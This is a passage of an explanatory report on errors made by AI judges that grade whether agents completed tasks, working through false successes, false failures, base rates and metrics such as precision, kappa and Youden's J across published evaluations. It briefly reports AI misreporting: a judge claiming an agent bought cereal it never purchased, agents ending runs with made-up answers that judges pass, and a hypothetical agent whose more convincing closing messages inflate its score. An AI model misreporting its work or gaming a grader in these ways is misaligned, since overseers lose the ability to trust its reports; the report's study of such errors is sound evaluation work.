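# False-success and false-failure errors of AI judges that grade agent task completion

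## What a success judge does and the two errors it can make

An AI agent is a program, now usually built around a large language model, that carries out a task by acting in software. It clicks through web pages, fills in forms, runs commands or edits code, then reports back. Developers need to know how often it succeeds. A person can check a few dozen runs, but people are too slow and expensive to check the thousands that go into a benchmark or a training set, so developers increasingly use a second AI system, called a judge (some papers call it a verifier or an evaluator). The judge reads the record of each run and decides whether it succeeded. It can pass a run that failed, which is a false success, or reject a run that did what the user asked, which is a false failure.

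*AgentRewardBench* (Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues, 2025), a collection of 1,302 web-agent runs with expert labels, includes a run in which a user asked an agent on a shopping site to buy the cheapest cereal with a graphic character on the box. The agent found the right product, a 10.4-ounce box of Cocoa Puffs, and added it to the cart. It then told the user that it had found the cereal and stopped without checking out. A judge built on GPT-4o still passed the run and wrote in its explanation that the agent had bought the cereal.

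A judge works from the agent's trajectory, which consists of the instruction, a sequence of observations and actions, and any reasoning the agent wrote down. In a browser, an observation is typically a screenshot plus a text version of the page. Few judges receive the whole trajectory. Some get only the last screenshot and a list of actions, and others get a sample of screenshots from the whole run. They cannot check the parts they don't receive, which can make their verdicts less accurate. *OpenComputer* (2026) reports that, on 120 completed tasks, a judge working from the trace and screenshots matched human verdicts 95 times, while hard-coded checks of the application's final state matched them 113 times. Some newer judges therefore do more than read the record. For example, the system in *Agent-as-a-Verifier* (2026) runs checks on the finished work, so it can support a rejection with an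 executable counterexample.

To show that the cereal verdict is wrong, we need a better verdict from another source, called the reference label. *AgentRewardBench* takes its reference labels from a team of six experts on web agents. Other studies use a test suite or a rule-based checker, which is a script that compares the agent's answer or the final state of a website with a stored solution.

Reference labels can also be wrong. Lù and colleagues describe a checker that required the exact string "Acadia National Park" and rejected an agent that gave the same answer in a full sentence. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) sorts recorded failures into genuine agent failures, completed work that the checker rejected, and broken tasks, where the specification is infeasible or the environment blocks completion. Human annotators also disagree. When a second annotator relabelled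 part of *AgentRewardBench*, the two annotators agreed on whether the agent had succeeded in 89.3% of cases.

Some of that disagreement is about what success means. In *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents*, Rosset, Sharma and colleagues (2026) judge success by whether a reasonable user would consider the task done. They admit that this leaves hard cases, such as an agent that books the right table through a different website from the one the user named. Here, "truly successful" therefore means "successful according to the reference label".

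### Four outcomes in 1,000 runs

Suppose an agent makes 1,000 runs and 100 of them succeed. A judge passes 80 of the 100 successes and 90 of the 900 failures. These invented numbers are enough to define the measures used here.

| | Judge passes | Judge rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run succeeded | 80 true successes | 20 false failures | 100 |
| Run failed | 90 false successes | 810 true failures | 900 |
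| Total | 170 | 830 | 1,000 |

By convention, success is the "positive" class, so a false success is a false positive and a false failure is a false negative. The cereal run would be one of the 90.

| Measure | Calculation | Share of what? | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 100 / 1,000 | all runs | 10% |
| Judged success rate | 170 / 1,000 | all runs | 17% |
| Recall, or true-positive rate (TPR) | 80 / 100 | runs that succeeded | 80% |
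| False-failure rate (FNR) | 20 / 100 | runs that succeeded | 20% |
| False-success rate (FPR) | 90 / 900 | runs that failed | 10% |
| Precision | 80 / 170 | runs the judge passed | 47% |

Most confusion about judges comes from the third column. Recall and the false-failure rate have the same denominator and add up to one. Precision and the false-success rate have different denominators and need not add up to one, although both depend on the same 90 failed runs. This judge wrongly passes only 10% of failed runs, but 53% of the runs it passes are failures, because there were nine times as many failed runs as successful ones. A developer needs the false-success rate to know how likely the judge is to catch a failed run, and precision to know how likely a passed run is to have succeeded.

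Specialists mix these up too. Lù and colleagues found no judge with precision above 70% and concluded that 30% of trajectories are wrongly marked as successful. The 30% applies only to trajectories that the judge passed, so the share of all trajectories can be much smaller. In the running example, false successes are 53% of passed runs but 9% of all runs. Rosset and colleagues made a similar mistake when they rechecked 30 runs that the *AgentRewardBench* annotators had labelled successful. They rejected eight and reported a false-positive rate of about 0.27, but 8/30 is one minus the precision of the human labels. Calculating a false-positive rate requires the total number of failed runs, and a sample drawn only from labelled successes leaves out the failures that the annotators correctly rejected.

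One more quantity is useful from the start. Recall minus the false-success rate is Youden's J, here 0.80 − 0.10 = 0.70. It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that passes failures as readily as successes. Li (2026), in *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents*, uses it to write the judged success rate in one line:

judged success rate = FPR + J × base rate

In the example, that is 0.10 + 0.70 × 0.10 = 0.17. With this judge, an agent that never succeeded would score 10%, and one that always succeeded would score 80%.

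### Four uses of a verdict

The simplest use of a judge is to report an agent's success rate. Each false success adds a run to the count of successes, and each false failure removes one. In the example, false successes add 90 runs and false failures remove 20, so an agent that succeeds on 10% of its runs appears on the leaderboard at 17%. The same judge would underestimate an agent that succeeds on 90% of its runs, reporting 73%.

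Developers also compare a new version of an agent with the old one, often to decide whether to release it. Li points out that this practice rests on a rarely stated assumption that an unchanged judge will make errors at the same rates on both versions. If the rates are the same, errors of either kind shrink the measured gap. A new version with 200 true successes would get 240 passes to the old version's 170, so a real gain of ten percentage points would look like seven. If the rates differ, either kind of error can create a false gap or reverse a real one. Suppose the new version is no better, but writes more convincing closing messages that raise the false-success rate from 10% to 15%. It would get 215 passes, an apparent gain of 4.5 percentage points. Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation*, warn that a judge that misclassifies even 10–15%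 of runs can shift agent rankings substantially.

A third use is to filter training data. Developers generate many runs, keep those that the judge passes and train a model to imitate them. False successes train the model to imitate failures; in the example, 90 of the 170 runs in the training set would be bad. False failures mostly make the set smaller. *CUA-Universe* (2026), which uses one judge both to filter data and to produce its headline score, says that wrongly rejected runs "cost data yield but do not inflate reported Score". That seems right when the rejections are scattered, but if a judge consistently rejects one way of doing a task, the model will get no examples of it.

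Finally, the verdict can serve as the reward in reinforcement learning, where an agent attempts tasks repeatedly and training makes the rewarded behaviour more likely. A false success then reinforces whatever the agent did in a failed run, such as stopping at the cart, and a false failure withholds the reward from behaviour that worked. Lù and colleagues argue for keeping false successes low because they add noise to the training signal, and treat false failures mainly as a loss of efficiency. Their argument is based on how the algorithms work, and testing it requires training experiments. Unlike in one-off filtering, the agent keeps changing in response to the judge, so an error that is rare at the beginning of training may become more common.

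### The judges of 2024

Language models were already grading chatbot answers when *WebVoyager* (He, Yao and colleagues, 2024) applied the idea to web agents. Its agent worked on 15 live websites, where prices and pages change, and only 22.3% of the 643 tasks had a stable correct answer to check against. People therefore graded the runs, and the researchers tried GPT-4V, an early OpenAI model that could read images, as a substitute. GPT-4V received the task, the agent's final answer and screenshots.

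The judge matched the human verdict on 85.3% of 300 tasks when it was given every screenshot. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond what the two raters' overall pass rates would produce by chance, was 0.70. Before discussion, the human annotators' agreement with one another was also 0.70, on a related version of kappa for several raters. When the judge was given only the last screenshot, agreement fell to 75.3% and kappa to 0.51. The measured success rate also varied with the judge model. The GPT-4V agent's rate was 57.1% with GPT-4V as the judge and 63.0% with GPT-4o.

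A few months later, *Autonomous Evaluation and Refinement of Digital Agents* (Pan, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) compared several judges with the rule-based checker of WebArena, a benchmark of 812 tasks on simulated websites. A two-stage judge, in which one model described the last screenshot in text and GPT-4 gave a verdict from that description, agreed with the checker 82.1% of the time. GPT-4V on its own agreed 80.6% of the time, though Lù and colleagues later quoted this lower figure as the best result. On 120 Android tasks, agreement with human labels was around 90% or higher.

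These numbers were encouraging, but the WebArena agent solved only 14.4% of its tasks, so a judge that rejected every run would have agreed with the checker about 86% of the time. An agreement rate also doesn't distinguish false successes from false failures.

Pan and colleagues also used a judge that scored individual steps to filter training data for an iPhone-controlling agent. Training on the filtered data raised the number of tasks the agent completed from 8 to 14 out of 52, while training on the unfiltered data raised it to 11. In another experiment, the judge decided whether a web agent should retry a task, and false failures seemed to do more harm than false successes. An agent that has to redo a task it has already completed nearly always fails the second time, whereas a false success only means the agent loses the chance to retry. For training data, false successes are usually considered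 worse, so which error is worse depends on how the verdicts are used.

The 2024 figures may not hold for current agents. The *WebVoyager* agent could take at most 15 steps, while *OSWorld-Pro* (2026) describes computer-use trajectories that run to hundreds of steps. *An Illusion of Progress?* (2025) found relatively low agreement between the *WebVoyager* judge and people on a newer set of agents, and even lower agreement on longer runs. A main cause was that the judge often passed failed runs that agents had ended with made-up answers.

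Arithmetic like that above shows what a pair of error rates implies, but the rates themselves have to be measured. Researchers do this by comparing judges' verdicts with reference labels, and the results hold only for the agents, tasks and labels in the sample. To find out what causes the errors to change, they run controlled tests that keep the runs fixed and vary the judge's prompt, the evidence it sees or its voting rule. Training experiments show how faulty verdicts affect an agent that learns from them, though a result with one training method may not hold for another.

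## How rare success distorts agreement, precision and other metrics

The judge in the running example passes 80 of the 100 successful runs and rejects 810 of the 900 failed ones, so it agrees with the reference labels on 89% of the 1,000 runs. A program that labeled every run a failure would agree with them on 90%.

Relative to a constant verdict of "failed" on all 1,000 runs, each successful run that a judge passes adds one agreement, and each failed run that it passes removes one. A judge therefore beats the constant verdict only if it passes more successful runs than failed ones, which means its precision must be above 50%. The judge in the running example passes 80 successful runs and 90 failed ones, so it has ten fewer agreements than the constant verdict.

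Some published judges also agree with the benchmark's checker less often than a constant verdict of failure would. *VeriCUA* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested judges on 169 runs from ScienceBoard, a benchmark of tasks in scientific desktop software, where the agent succeeded on 23.7% of runs. A vision-language model that saw the final screenshot had a precision of 42.9% and agreed with the checker on 71.6% of runs. Marking every run as failed would have agreed on 76.3%. Another judge, which wrote a script for each task to inspect the machine, had a precision of 50.9% and agreed on one more run than the constant verdict would have. The screenshot judge passed 60% of the successes and only 25% of the failures, so its verdicts still carry some information, which the agreement rate reflects poorly.

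### The same judge on a stronger agent

Suppose the judge in the running example instead grades a better agent that succeeds on 500 of its 1,000 runs. If the judge's error rates stay the same, it passes 400 of the successes and 50 of the failures.

| Metric | Judge, 10% base rate | Judge, 50% base rate | "Always failed", 10% base rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement | 89% | 85% | 90% |
| Precision | 47% | 89% | undefined |
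| F1 | 0.59 | 0.84 | 0 |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.53 | 0.70 | 0 |
| Matthews correlation | 0.56 | 0.70 | 0 (by convention) |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.50 |
| Youden's J | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0 |

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall. It equals 2 × true successes / (2 × true successes + false successes + false failures), which here is 160 / (160 + 90 + 20) = 0.59.

Kappa takes a little more work. The judge passes 17% of runs and 10% of runs succeed. If verdicts and labels had nothing to do with each other, they would both be "success" on 0.17 × 0.10 = 1.7% of runs and both "failed" on 0.83 × 0.90 = 74.7%, for a chance agreement of 76.4%. Kappa is the observed agreement above that level, as a share of the most there could be:

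kappa = (0.89 − 0.764) / (1 − 0.764) = 0.53

At the 50% base rate chance agreement is only 50%, and kappa rises to 0.70. The judge is no better than before.

The share of successful runs doesn't affect J or balanced accuracy, because each combines one rate calculated only on successes with another calculated only on failures. *Mind your prevalence!* (Guesné, Hanser and colleagues, 2024), a paper on models that predict the toxicity of chemicals, shows that balanced accuracy equals the accuracy a classifier would have on a test set split evenly between positives and negatives. This is why agreement and balanced accuracy are both 85% in the middle column. The paper also constructs an example in which a classifier does worse on both classes in a second test set than in the first, but its accuracy, kappa and Matthews correlation all rise, only because the two sets contain different shares of positives.

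### What a pass is worth

Of all runs, a share equal to recall × base rate both succeed and pass. Another share, FPR × (1 − base rate), fail and pass anyway. Precision is the first of these divided by their sum:

precision = (recall × base rate) / (recall × base rate + FPR × (1 − base rate))

With the running numbers, precision is 0.08 / (0.08 + 0.09) = 47%. The formula is easier to use as odds. Before judging, the odds that a run succeeded are 1 to 9. The judge passes 80% of successes and 10% of failures, so a pass multiplies the odds by eight, to 8 to 9. With the stronger agent, the odds start at 1 to 1 and rise to 8 to 1, or 89%.

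When success is rare, a judge has to be very strict to be precise. To reach 90% precision on the weak agent, a pass from the judge would have to raise the odds of success from 1:9 to 9:1, a factor of 81. A judge with 80% recall would therefore have to pass fewer than 1% of failed runs. *The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) is more reliable than balanced accuracy* (Chicco, Tötsch and Jurman, 2021) gives a more extreme example, in which about one case in a thousand is positive. The classifier catches 99% of positives and wrongly flags 5% of negatives, so its J is 0.94, but only 2% of the cases it flags are positive.

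Rejections, by contrast, are more reliable when success is rare. Of the 830 runs by the weak agent that the running judge rejected, 810 (98%) had really failed. For the stronger agent the figure is 82%, so nearly one in five rejected runs was a success.

### Overstating weak agents and understating strong ones

The same two shares give the judged success rate. The judge passes recall × base rate of successful runs plus FPR × (1 − base rate) of failed ones. Collecting the terms that contain the base rate gives the formula that Li uses:

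judged success rate = FPR + (recall − FPR) × base rate = FPR + J × base rate

As before, the judge measures the weak agent's 10% success rate as 17%, but it measures the stronger agent's 50% as 0.10 + 0.70 × 0.50 = 45%. It overstates one rate and understates the other, even though its error rates are the same for both agents, because the weak agent has more failures that the judge can pass by mistake and fewer successes that it can wrongly reject.

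Subtracting the base rate gives the bias:

bias = FPR × (1 − base rate) − FNR × base rate

False successes and false failures cancel out in the judged success rate when the base rate equals FPR / (FPR + FNR), here 0.10 / 0.30, or one third. In 900 runs with 300 successes, the judge would make 60 errors of each kind and report the right success rate despite 120 wrong verdicts. A judged rate that matches the human one on a benchmark is therefore weak evidence that the individual verdicts are sound. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) found in simulations that the errors cancel at a base rate of 50% when the two error rates are equal. Any judge that makes both kinds of error has one base rate at which its raw success rate happens to be unbiased. Fiedler (2026) therefore slightly overstates the case in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* by saying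 that the raw rate is unbiased only if the judge is perfect.

The formula also gives how much the judge shrinks the gap between two agents. The FPR term cancels when one agent's measured success rate is subtracted from the other's, so the measured gap is the true gap multiplied by J, and the 40 percentage points between the weak and strong agents become 28. If J is above zero and the judge's error rates are the same for both agents, the better agent still scores higher on average.

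A smaller gap is harder to detect, though. Suppose a developer wants an 80% chance of detecting the difference between agents that succeed 10% and 15% of the time, at the usual 5% significance level. This takes about 680 runs of each agent with perfect labels, but about 1,950 with the judge in the running example. Solving the formula for the true rate, as *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) proposes, removes the bias on average but doesn't recover the information lost to the judge's errors.

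### The case for Youden's J

*Balanced Accuracy* (Collot, Fraser and colleagues, 2025) bases its advice for choosing a judge on this shrinkage. The advice is for developers who compare models by how often something happens, such as a passed task or a broken safety rule. The paper argues that the best judge for showing such differences is the one that shrinks them least, which is the one with the highest J. It recommends reporting balanced accuracy, (J + 1)/2, which always ranks judges in the same order as J, because its scale is more familiar.

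They also want a metric that does not depend on the mix of classes in the labelled examples, counts errors on both classes, and means the same thing whichever class people call positive. Precision and F1 do not meet the last requirement. If failure were the positive class, the judge in the running example would have a precision of 98% instead of 47%, and an F1 of 0.94 instead of 0.59.

F1 also leaves out true failures, which matters more as agents improve. For an agent that succeeds on 90% of its runs, the judge in the running example has an F1 of 0.88, while a program that printed "success" every time would get 0.95.

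In one of their two worked cases, from safety testing, 83 of 1,000 labelled responses broke the rules. Judge A caught 76% of them and wrongly flagged 15% of the rest; Judge B caught 57% and wrongly flagged 8%. B has higher accuracy (0.90 versus 0.85), precision and F1, but A has the higher J (0.61 versus 0.49). If one model broke the rules ten percentage points more often than another, A would show a 6.1-point gap and B a 4.9-point gap.

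A simulation supports this. Choosing a judge by balanced accuracy found the one that ranked models best in 75% of cases, against 68% for accuracy. However, the simulation drew each judge's recall and FPR at random between 0 and 1, so half of the judges were worse than chance, and it did not test kappa or the Matthews correlation.

The argument assumes, as Li points out, that the judge's error rates are the same for every model under comparison. Collot and colleagues state this assumption explicitly and note that it fails when judges favour outputs from related models. A high J still helps when the rates differ only slightly, because a two-point difference in FPR distorts a judged gap of seven points less than a gap of three.

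J also does not show which kind of error a judge makes. A judge with 80% recall and a 10% false-success rate has the same J as one with 99% recall and a 29% false-success rate. On the weak agent's runs, the first judge passes 90 failures and the second passes 261.

### When precision is the better guide

That difference matters most to people collecting training data. For this reason, Lù and colleagues use precision as their main metric and report recall and F1 as secondary metrics.

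Suppose a stricter judge passes 50% of successes and 1% of failures. Its J is only 0.49, compared with 0.70 for the judge in the running example. From 1,000 runs of the weak agent, the stricter judge would keep 50 good runs and 9 bad ones, a precision of 85%, while the original judge would keep 80 good and 90 bad. A developer who needs 80 good examples could make 1,600 runs with the stricter judge and end up with about 14 bad ones. If the extra runs cost little, the stricter judge is clearly the better choice despite its lower J.

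Precision doesn't account for the runs a judge rejects. In the second case from Collot and colleagues, one judge has a precision of 100% but finds only 20% of the positives. A training set built with such a judge could be free of false successes but lack variety, for example if the judge passes only short and obvious runs.

A developer also cannot carry a precision figure from one project to another. The 47% and the 89% in the table above are both for the same judge. A published precision is useful for choosing a filter only if the published base rate is close to the base rate of the runs to be filtered. Otherwise, it is better to recalculate precision with the formula from the published recall and FPR, assuming those two rates hold for the new runs.

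### Kappa and the Matthews correlation

Kappa at least gives no credit to a judge that always returns the same verdict, since that judge always scores zero. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) tested 21 judges on chatbot answers and, in *Reliability without Validity*, argue for using kappa over raw agreement. Raw agreement was higher than kappa for every judge, by 34 to 41 points on one benchmark, though I wouldn't read much into the size of that gap.

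The running judge's own gap is 36 points with the weak agent and 15 with the strong one. Norman and colleagues also excluded ties from the agreement figure, which probably explains much of the difference on that benchmark.

A better argument for kappa is that reference labels are fallible, so it makes sense to treat the judge as one more annotator. Rosset and colleagues do this on 106 web-agent runs. Their judge's kappa with the human labels was 0.58, and the human annotators' kappa with one another was 0.53 to 0.57. The comparison is fair because both figures come from the same runs, so the base rate affects them in much the same way.

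Kappa can mislead when it is compared across sets of runs with different success rates. On the 106 runs, where about 16% succeeded, the *WebVoyager* judge with GPT-4o had a J of 0.28 and a kappa of 0.13. On another set, where a little over half succeeded, its J was 0.31 and its kappa was 0.31. Someone reading only the kappas would conclude that the judge was far worse on the 106 runs, though its J was nearly the same. *Why Cohen's Kappa should be avoided as performance measure in classification* (Delgado and Tibau, 2019) shows that with unbalanced classes, a worse classifier can even get the higher kappa.

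*AdversaBench* (2026) explains that kappa collapses when one label dominates because chance agreement rises towards observed agreement. With a base rate of 1%, the judge in the running example would still agree with the labels 90% of the time, but its kappa would be 0.12. Some researchers use other statistics instead. *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026), for example, omits kappa because its labels are skewed and reports raw agreement, PABAK and Gwet's AC1.

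For judging success, PABAK, a version of kappa adjusted for prevalence, brings back the original problem. With two labels, it equals twice the agreement minus one, so on the weak agent the judge in the running example gets 0.78 and "always failed" gets 0.80. AC1 estimates chance agreement differently, but the result is similar, with 0.86 for the judge and 0.89 for the constant verdict.

The Matthews correlation is the ordinary correlation between verdicts and labels when both are written as 0 or 1. Chicco and colleagues prefer it as a default because it is high only when recall, precision and their two counterparts for failures are all high. They show that it equals J multiplied by a factor that depends on the base rate and the judged rate:

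Matthews correlation = J × √[base rate × (1 − base rate) / (judged rate × (1 − judged rate))]

For the weak agent, that is 0.70 × √(0.09 / 0.141) = 0.56. The square-root factor makes the metric unsuitable for comparing judges across datasets, as Chicco and colleagues accept. In their example, a classifier that is right on 80% of each class scores 0.3 on a set with 5% positives, while one right on only 70% of each class scores 0.4 on a balanced set.

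But the same factor accounts for noise, which J leaves out. To detect a small difference between two agents, a developer needs enough runs for the judged gap to stand out from random variation. The judged gap is J times the true gap, and the variance of each judged rate is proportional to judged rate × (1 − judged rate). The developer therefore needs 1/(Matthews correlation)² times as many runs as with perfect labels. For the judge in the running example, that is about 3.2 times as many near a 10% base rate and twice as many near 50%.

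This weakens the worked cases in Collot and colleagues. In the safety case, both judges have a Matthews correlation of about 0.42, so neither is noticeably better at detecting a small difference near that base rate. In the other case, 20% of responses are positive. Judge A correctly flags 25% of them and wrongly flags 2.5% of the rest, while Judge B correctly flags 20% and wrongly flags none. Collot and colleagues consider A the better judge because its J is 0.225, against 0.20 for B. But J measures only how much of a true difference remains in the judge's results, and detecting that difference also depends on the noise. Near that base rate, a developer would need about a third more responses with A than with B to detect the same small difference.

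### Few successes make recall uncertain

These calculations treat recall and FPR as known, but researchers estimate them from labelled runs. When success is rare, the recall estimate is based on very few successful runs.

The 106 runs that Rosset and colleagues used are a good example. The published rates fit 17 successes and 89 failures. WebJudge, a judge that selects the most relevant screenshots, passed 12 of the 17 successes when it ran on GPT-5.2, for a recall of 71%. The Wilson interval, a standard 95% confidence interval that works reasonably well for small samples, uses n = 17, p = 12/17 = 0.706 and z = 1.96:

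centre = (p + z²/2n) / (1 + z²/n) = (0.706 + 0.113) / 1.226 = 0.668

half-width = z × √[p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²] / (1 + z²/n) = 1.96 × 0.125 / 1.226 = 0.199

The interval for WebJudge's recall runs from 47% to 87%, so it might reject about half of all successes or only about one in eight. The *WebVoyager* judge on the same model had a recall of 82%, but it accepted only two more successful runs than WebJudge.

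The estimate of the false-success rate is more precise. WebJudge passed 23 of the 89 failures, or 26%, with an interval from 18% to 36%. The uncertainty in both rates carries over to J, which is estimated at 0.45, with a rough interval from 0.21 to 0.68. About 85% of the variance in J comes from the 17 successes. Overall agreement is 74%, give or take eight points, and looks much more precise only because most of the runs are failures.

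Estimating a recall of 80% to within five percentage points takes about 250 labelled successes. At a base rate of 10%, that requires labelling about 2,500 randomly chosen runs. Labelling only the runs that the judge passed would take less work and is enough to estimate precision, but it cannot reveal false failures. In the running example, the 20 false failures are among 830 rejected runs, so an annotator would read about 40 rejected runs to find each one.

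Labelling errors also distort the metrics more when successes are rare. Suppose annotators label every true success correctly but also mark 2% of the failures as successes. With 900 failures, that adds 18 wrong labels to the 100 right ones. If the judge passes those 18 runs no more often than other failures, it will pass about 82 of the 118 labelled successes, and its measured recall will be 69% instead of 80%. The same 2% error rate would have little effect with the stronger agent because it would add only 10 wrong labels to 500 right ones.

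## What published judge evaluations report

A reader needs both a judge's recall and its false-success rate to predict how the judge will do on another agent, but many published evaluations do not give both. Some report a summary metric that mixes the two kinds of error, and others label only the runs that the judge accepted.

The table below compares nine evaluations from 2025 and 2026, including three not yet introduced in this report. *MM-ToolSandBox* (Ma, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tests agents that act on photos and screenshots in simulated phone apps. *ANCHOR* (Wei, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) generates training runs for desktop agents and filters them with a judge. *CUARewardBench* (Youtu-Agent Team, 2025) is a labelled set for testing judges on desktop tasks. The nine are not a systematic sample, so the share that report well is weak evidence about the field.

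| Evaluation | Labelled runs | Base rate | Metrics given | Can a reader work out both error rates? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ma and colleagues | 100 | 44% | Four counts, agreement, kappa, FPR, FNR | Yes |
| Rosset and colleagues | 106, plus an internal set | About 16% on the 106 | Kappa, FPR, FNR | Yes |
| Sun and colleagues | 169, plus two other sets | 24% on the 169 | Precision, recall, F1, accuracy, FPR | Yes |
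| *CUARewardBench* | 272 | 51% | Precision, recall, their counterparts for failures, accuracy | Yes |
| *CUA-Universe* | 960 | About 55% after reweighting | Precision, share of rejections that were wrong, agreement, kappa | Yes, using its acceptance rates |
| Lù and colleagues | 1,302 | Not given beside the judge scores | Precision, recall, F1 | FNR yes; FPR only with the base rate |
| *OSWorld-Pro* | Runs on 305 tasks | Not given beside the judge scores | Macro-F1, subgoal accuracy, mean error in share of subgoals completed | No |
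| Wei and colleagues | 100, all accepted | Unknown | "Accuracy", which is really precision | No |
| *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* | 150, all rejected | Unknown | Cause of each rejection | No |

### Four counts from 100 runs

Ma and colleagues give the most complete report. They took 20 runs from each of five agent configurations and had three experts label all 100 without seeing the judge's verdicts. The experts received the same information as the judge, so differences in information could not explain disagreements. Pairs of experts agreed on 89% of runs on average, and the majority vote became the reference label.

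The main judge, Claude 4.5 Sonnet, passed 32 of the 44 successes and 2 of the 56 failures. Its false-failure rate is therefore 27% (95% Wilson interval about 16–42%), and its false-success rate is 3.6% (about 1–12%). The agreement rate alone doesn't show this imbalance. A judge built on the open-weight model Qwen 3.5-397B agreed with the experts on 87 runs, compared with 86 for Sonnet, but it wrongly passed 18% of the failures and wrongly rejected 7% of the successes.

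Ma and colleagues say their published success rates should be read as a lower bound because the judge is strict. That holds for strong agents. But at the error rates these counts imply, false successes and false failures cancel when an agent's true success rate is about 12%, and below that the judge overstates success. The weakest agent in the benchmark scored 11.6%, so its score would be about right if the judge's error rates apply to it, but none of the 100 labelled runs came from that agent.

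### Audits of one verdict

Wei and colleagues also had annotators check 100 runs. They report that their judge agreed with the annotators on 87, "yielding an accuracy of 87%". But they drew the sample after verification, to check the runs the filter had admitted. If the judge had passed all 100, the 13 disagreements are all false successes and the 87% is its precision.

The 87% figure is useful for assessing a training set. If it holds for all 1,777 runs in the set Wei and colleagues built, about 230 of them are failures, though they describe most of the disagreements as borderline. But the figure provides almost no evidence of how well the judge separates success from failure, because a judge that passed every run would also get 87% if 87% of the runs had succeeded.

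The base rate of success may well have been high, because the pipeline adjusts the task to fit the run. If the agent departs from its instruction, for example by choosing font size 19 instead of 20, a model can rewrite the instruction to match what the agent did. Another model then summarises the finished run as a task description, and the judge checks the run against that description. The same judge could have much lower precision on tasks with fixed instructions.

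*How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* audits 150 runs that benchmark checkers had recorded as failures. Two language models labelled the runs, and two groups of people, working blind, relabelled the 74 on which the models disagreed and 30 on which they agreed. The audit can uncover completed work that a checker rejected, but not failed work that a checker passed. It doesn't give a false-failure rate either, because that also requires the number of successes that the checkers accepted.

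### Turning two audits into error rates

*CUA-Universe* uses a judge that scores each run from 0 to 1 and accepts those scoring 0.75 or above. For each of 16 desktop applications, three annotators who could not see the scores labelled 30 accepted and 30 rejected runs. They found full successes in 475 of the 480 accepted runs and 25 of the 480 rejected runs.

The paper calls the second figure, 25/480 or 5.2%, the judge's false-negative rate, but it is the share of the judge's rejections that were wrong. Its denominator leaves out most of the successful runs because the judge accepted them.

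Converting one into the other requires the judge's acceptance rate in normal use, since the researchers chose the even split between accepted and rejected runs themselves. The paper gives this rate for each application, and it ranges from 46% to 59%. If every application contributes equally to 10,000 runs, the judge accepts 5,288, of which 5,234 are full successes, and rejects 4,712, of which 251 are full successes. Then:

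FNR = 251 / (5,234 + 251) = 4.6%

FPR = 54 / (54 + 4,461) = 1.2%

These counts also give the paper's reweighted agreement of 97.0% and kappa of 0.94, so only the label on the 5.2% figure is wrong.

It makes little difference here because the judge accepts about half of all runs. If the judge accepted only 10% and both audit results stayed the same, 1,000 runs would include 99 successes among the 100 accepted and 47 among the 900 rejected, for a false-failure rate of 32%. If it accepted 90%, the rate would be 0.6%.

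*CUARewardBench* separately reports recall and negative predictive value, which is the share of rejected runs that really failed. One small judge in its tests, trained on Chrome tasks, rejected 111 of 139 successful runs, a false-failure rate of 80%. Of all the runs it rejected, 48% were successes, and mistaking this figure for the false-failure rate would make the judge look much better.

The 30% figure from Lù and colleagues also has the wrong denominator, because it is a share of the runs the judge passed. The size of the resulting error depends on how many runs actually succeeded. Their most precise judge had a precision of 69.8% and a recall of 83.1%. If 30% of the runs had succeeded, it would have wrongly passed 11% of all runs and 15% of the failed ones. If half had succeeded, it would have wrongly passed 18% of all runs and 36% of the failed ones.

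### What counts as success

The low error rates in *CUA-Universe* also depend on treating partial success as failure. Of the 480 rejected runs, 406 were partial successes and 49 were outright failures. According to the paper, the judge would have no false successes if partial successes counted as successes. However, its false-failure rate would rise to about 44%.

The researchers wanted a training filter that rejects partial successes. But the benchmark's headline number is the average of the judge's raw scores, so a run scored 0.6 still adds to the total. An audit of accept-or-reject decisions at a threshold of 0.75 doesn't directly test that average.

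Papers also define success differently. In their baseline prompt, Wang and colleagues tell mobile judges to decide by whether the agent achieved the main objective, even if it did so partway through the run. The annotators for *CUARewardBench* also fail a run that leaves harmful side effects that someone would have to fix. A judge that follows the first definition could give false successes under the second without misreading anything on the screen.

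Some judges can also leave a run undecided. One ensemble in *CUARewardBench* gives a verdict only when all its members agree, and its recall is 57%. The published figures imply that it passed 79 of the 139 successes, rejected 6 and left 54 undecided. Sun and colleagues count undecided runs as failures, so by their method the ensemble would have 60 false failures (43%) instead of 6.

### Scores for steps and subgoals

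*OSWorld-Pro* has by far the most human labels, at 67,264, but its judge scores are hard to turn into error rates for task completion. For each step, the judge identifies the agent's current subgoal and decides whether that subgoal is feasible, whether the step makes progress and whether it completes the subgoal. The paper scores each answer with macro-F1, the average of the F1 for "yes" and the F1 for "no". On a balanced set, a judge that wrongly passes 10% of failures and wrongly rejects 20% of successes gets the same macro-F1 as one with those rates reversed.

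The completion score also covers only the steps where the judge answered the earlier questions correctly. The best judge, GPT-5.6-Sol, scored 94.3 on completion, close to the human score of 97.6, but that score leaves out the steps where it got feasibility wrong. On feasibility it scored only 61.9, while people scored 91.6.

Two broader measures avoid that filter. The same judge gave the right final status for 94.1% of subgoals, compared with 95.6% for people. Its estimate of the share of subgoals completed in a task was off by an average of seven percentage points. This is an absolute error, so it doesn't show whether the judge gave too much credit or too little.

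The benchmark also reports how often agents complete every subgoal in a task, and tasks have 9.2 subgoals on average. If errors on subgoals were independent, a judge with 94.1% accuracy would judge every subgoal correctly in about 57% of tasks. The real figure is likely higher, because later subgoals depend on earlier ones and the errors probably cluster. A count of whole tasks that the judge wrongly passed or failed would directly measure its accuracy on whole tasks.

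### High agreement on a rare behaviour

In *What the Trace Shows and What the Label Says*, Adeniji, Shilpika and Papka (2026) audited simple rules that label an agent's behaviour. They gave agents arithmetic problems and a calculator that sometimes returned wrong results. Under one rule, an agent counted as having checked the calculator if it repeated an earlier calculation. A human reviewer labelled 81 runs for the same behaviour, and the rule's labels matched the reviewer's on 67 (83%).

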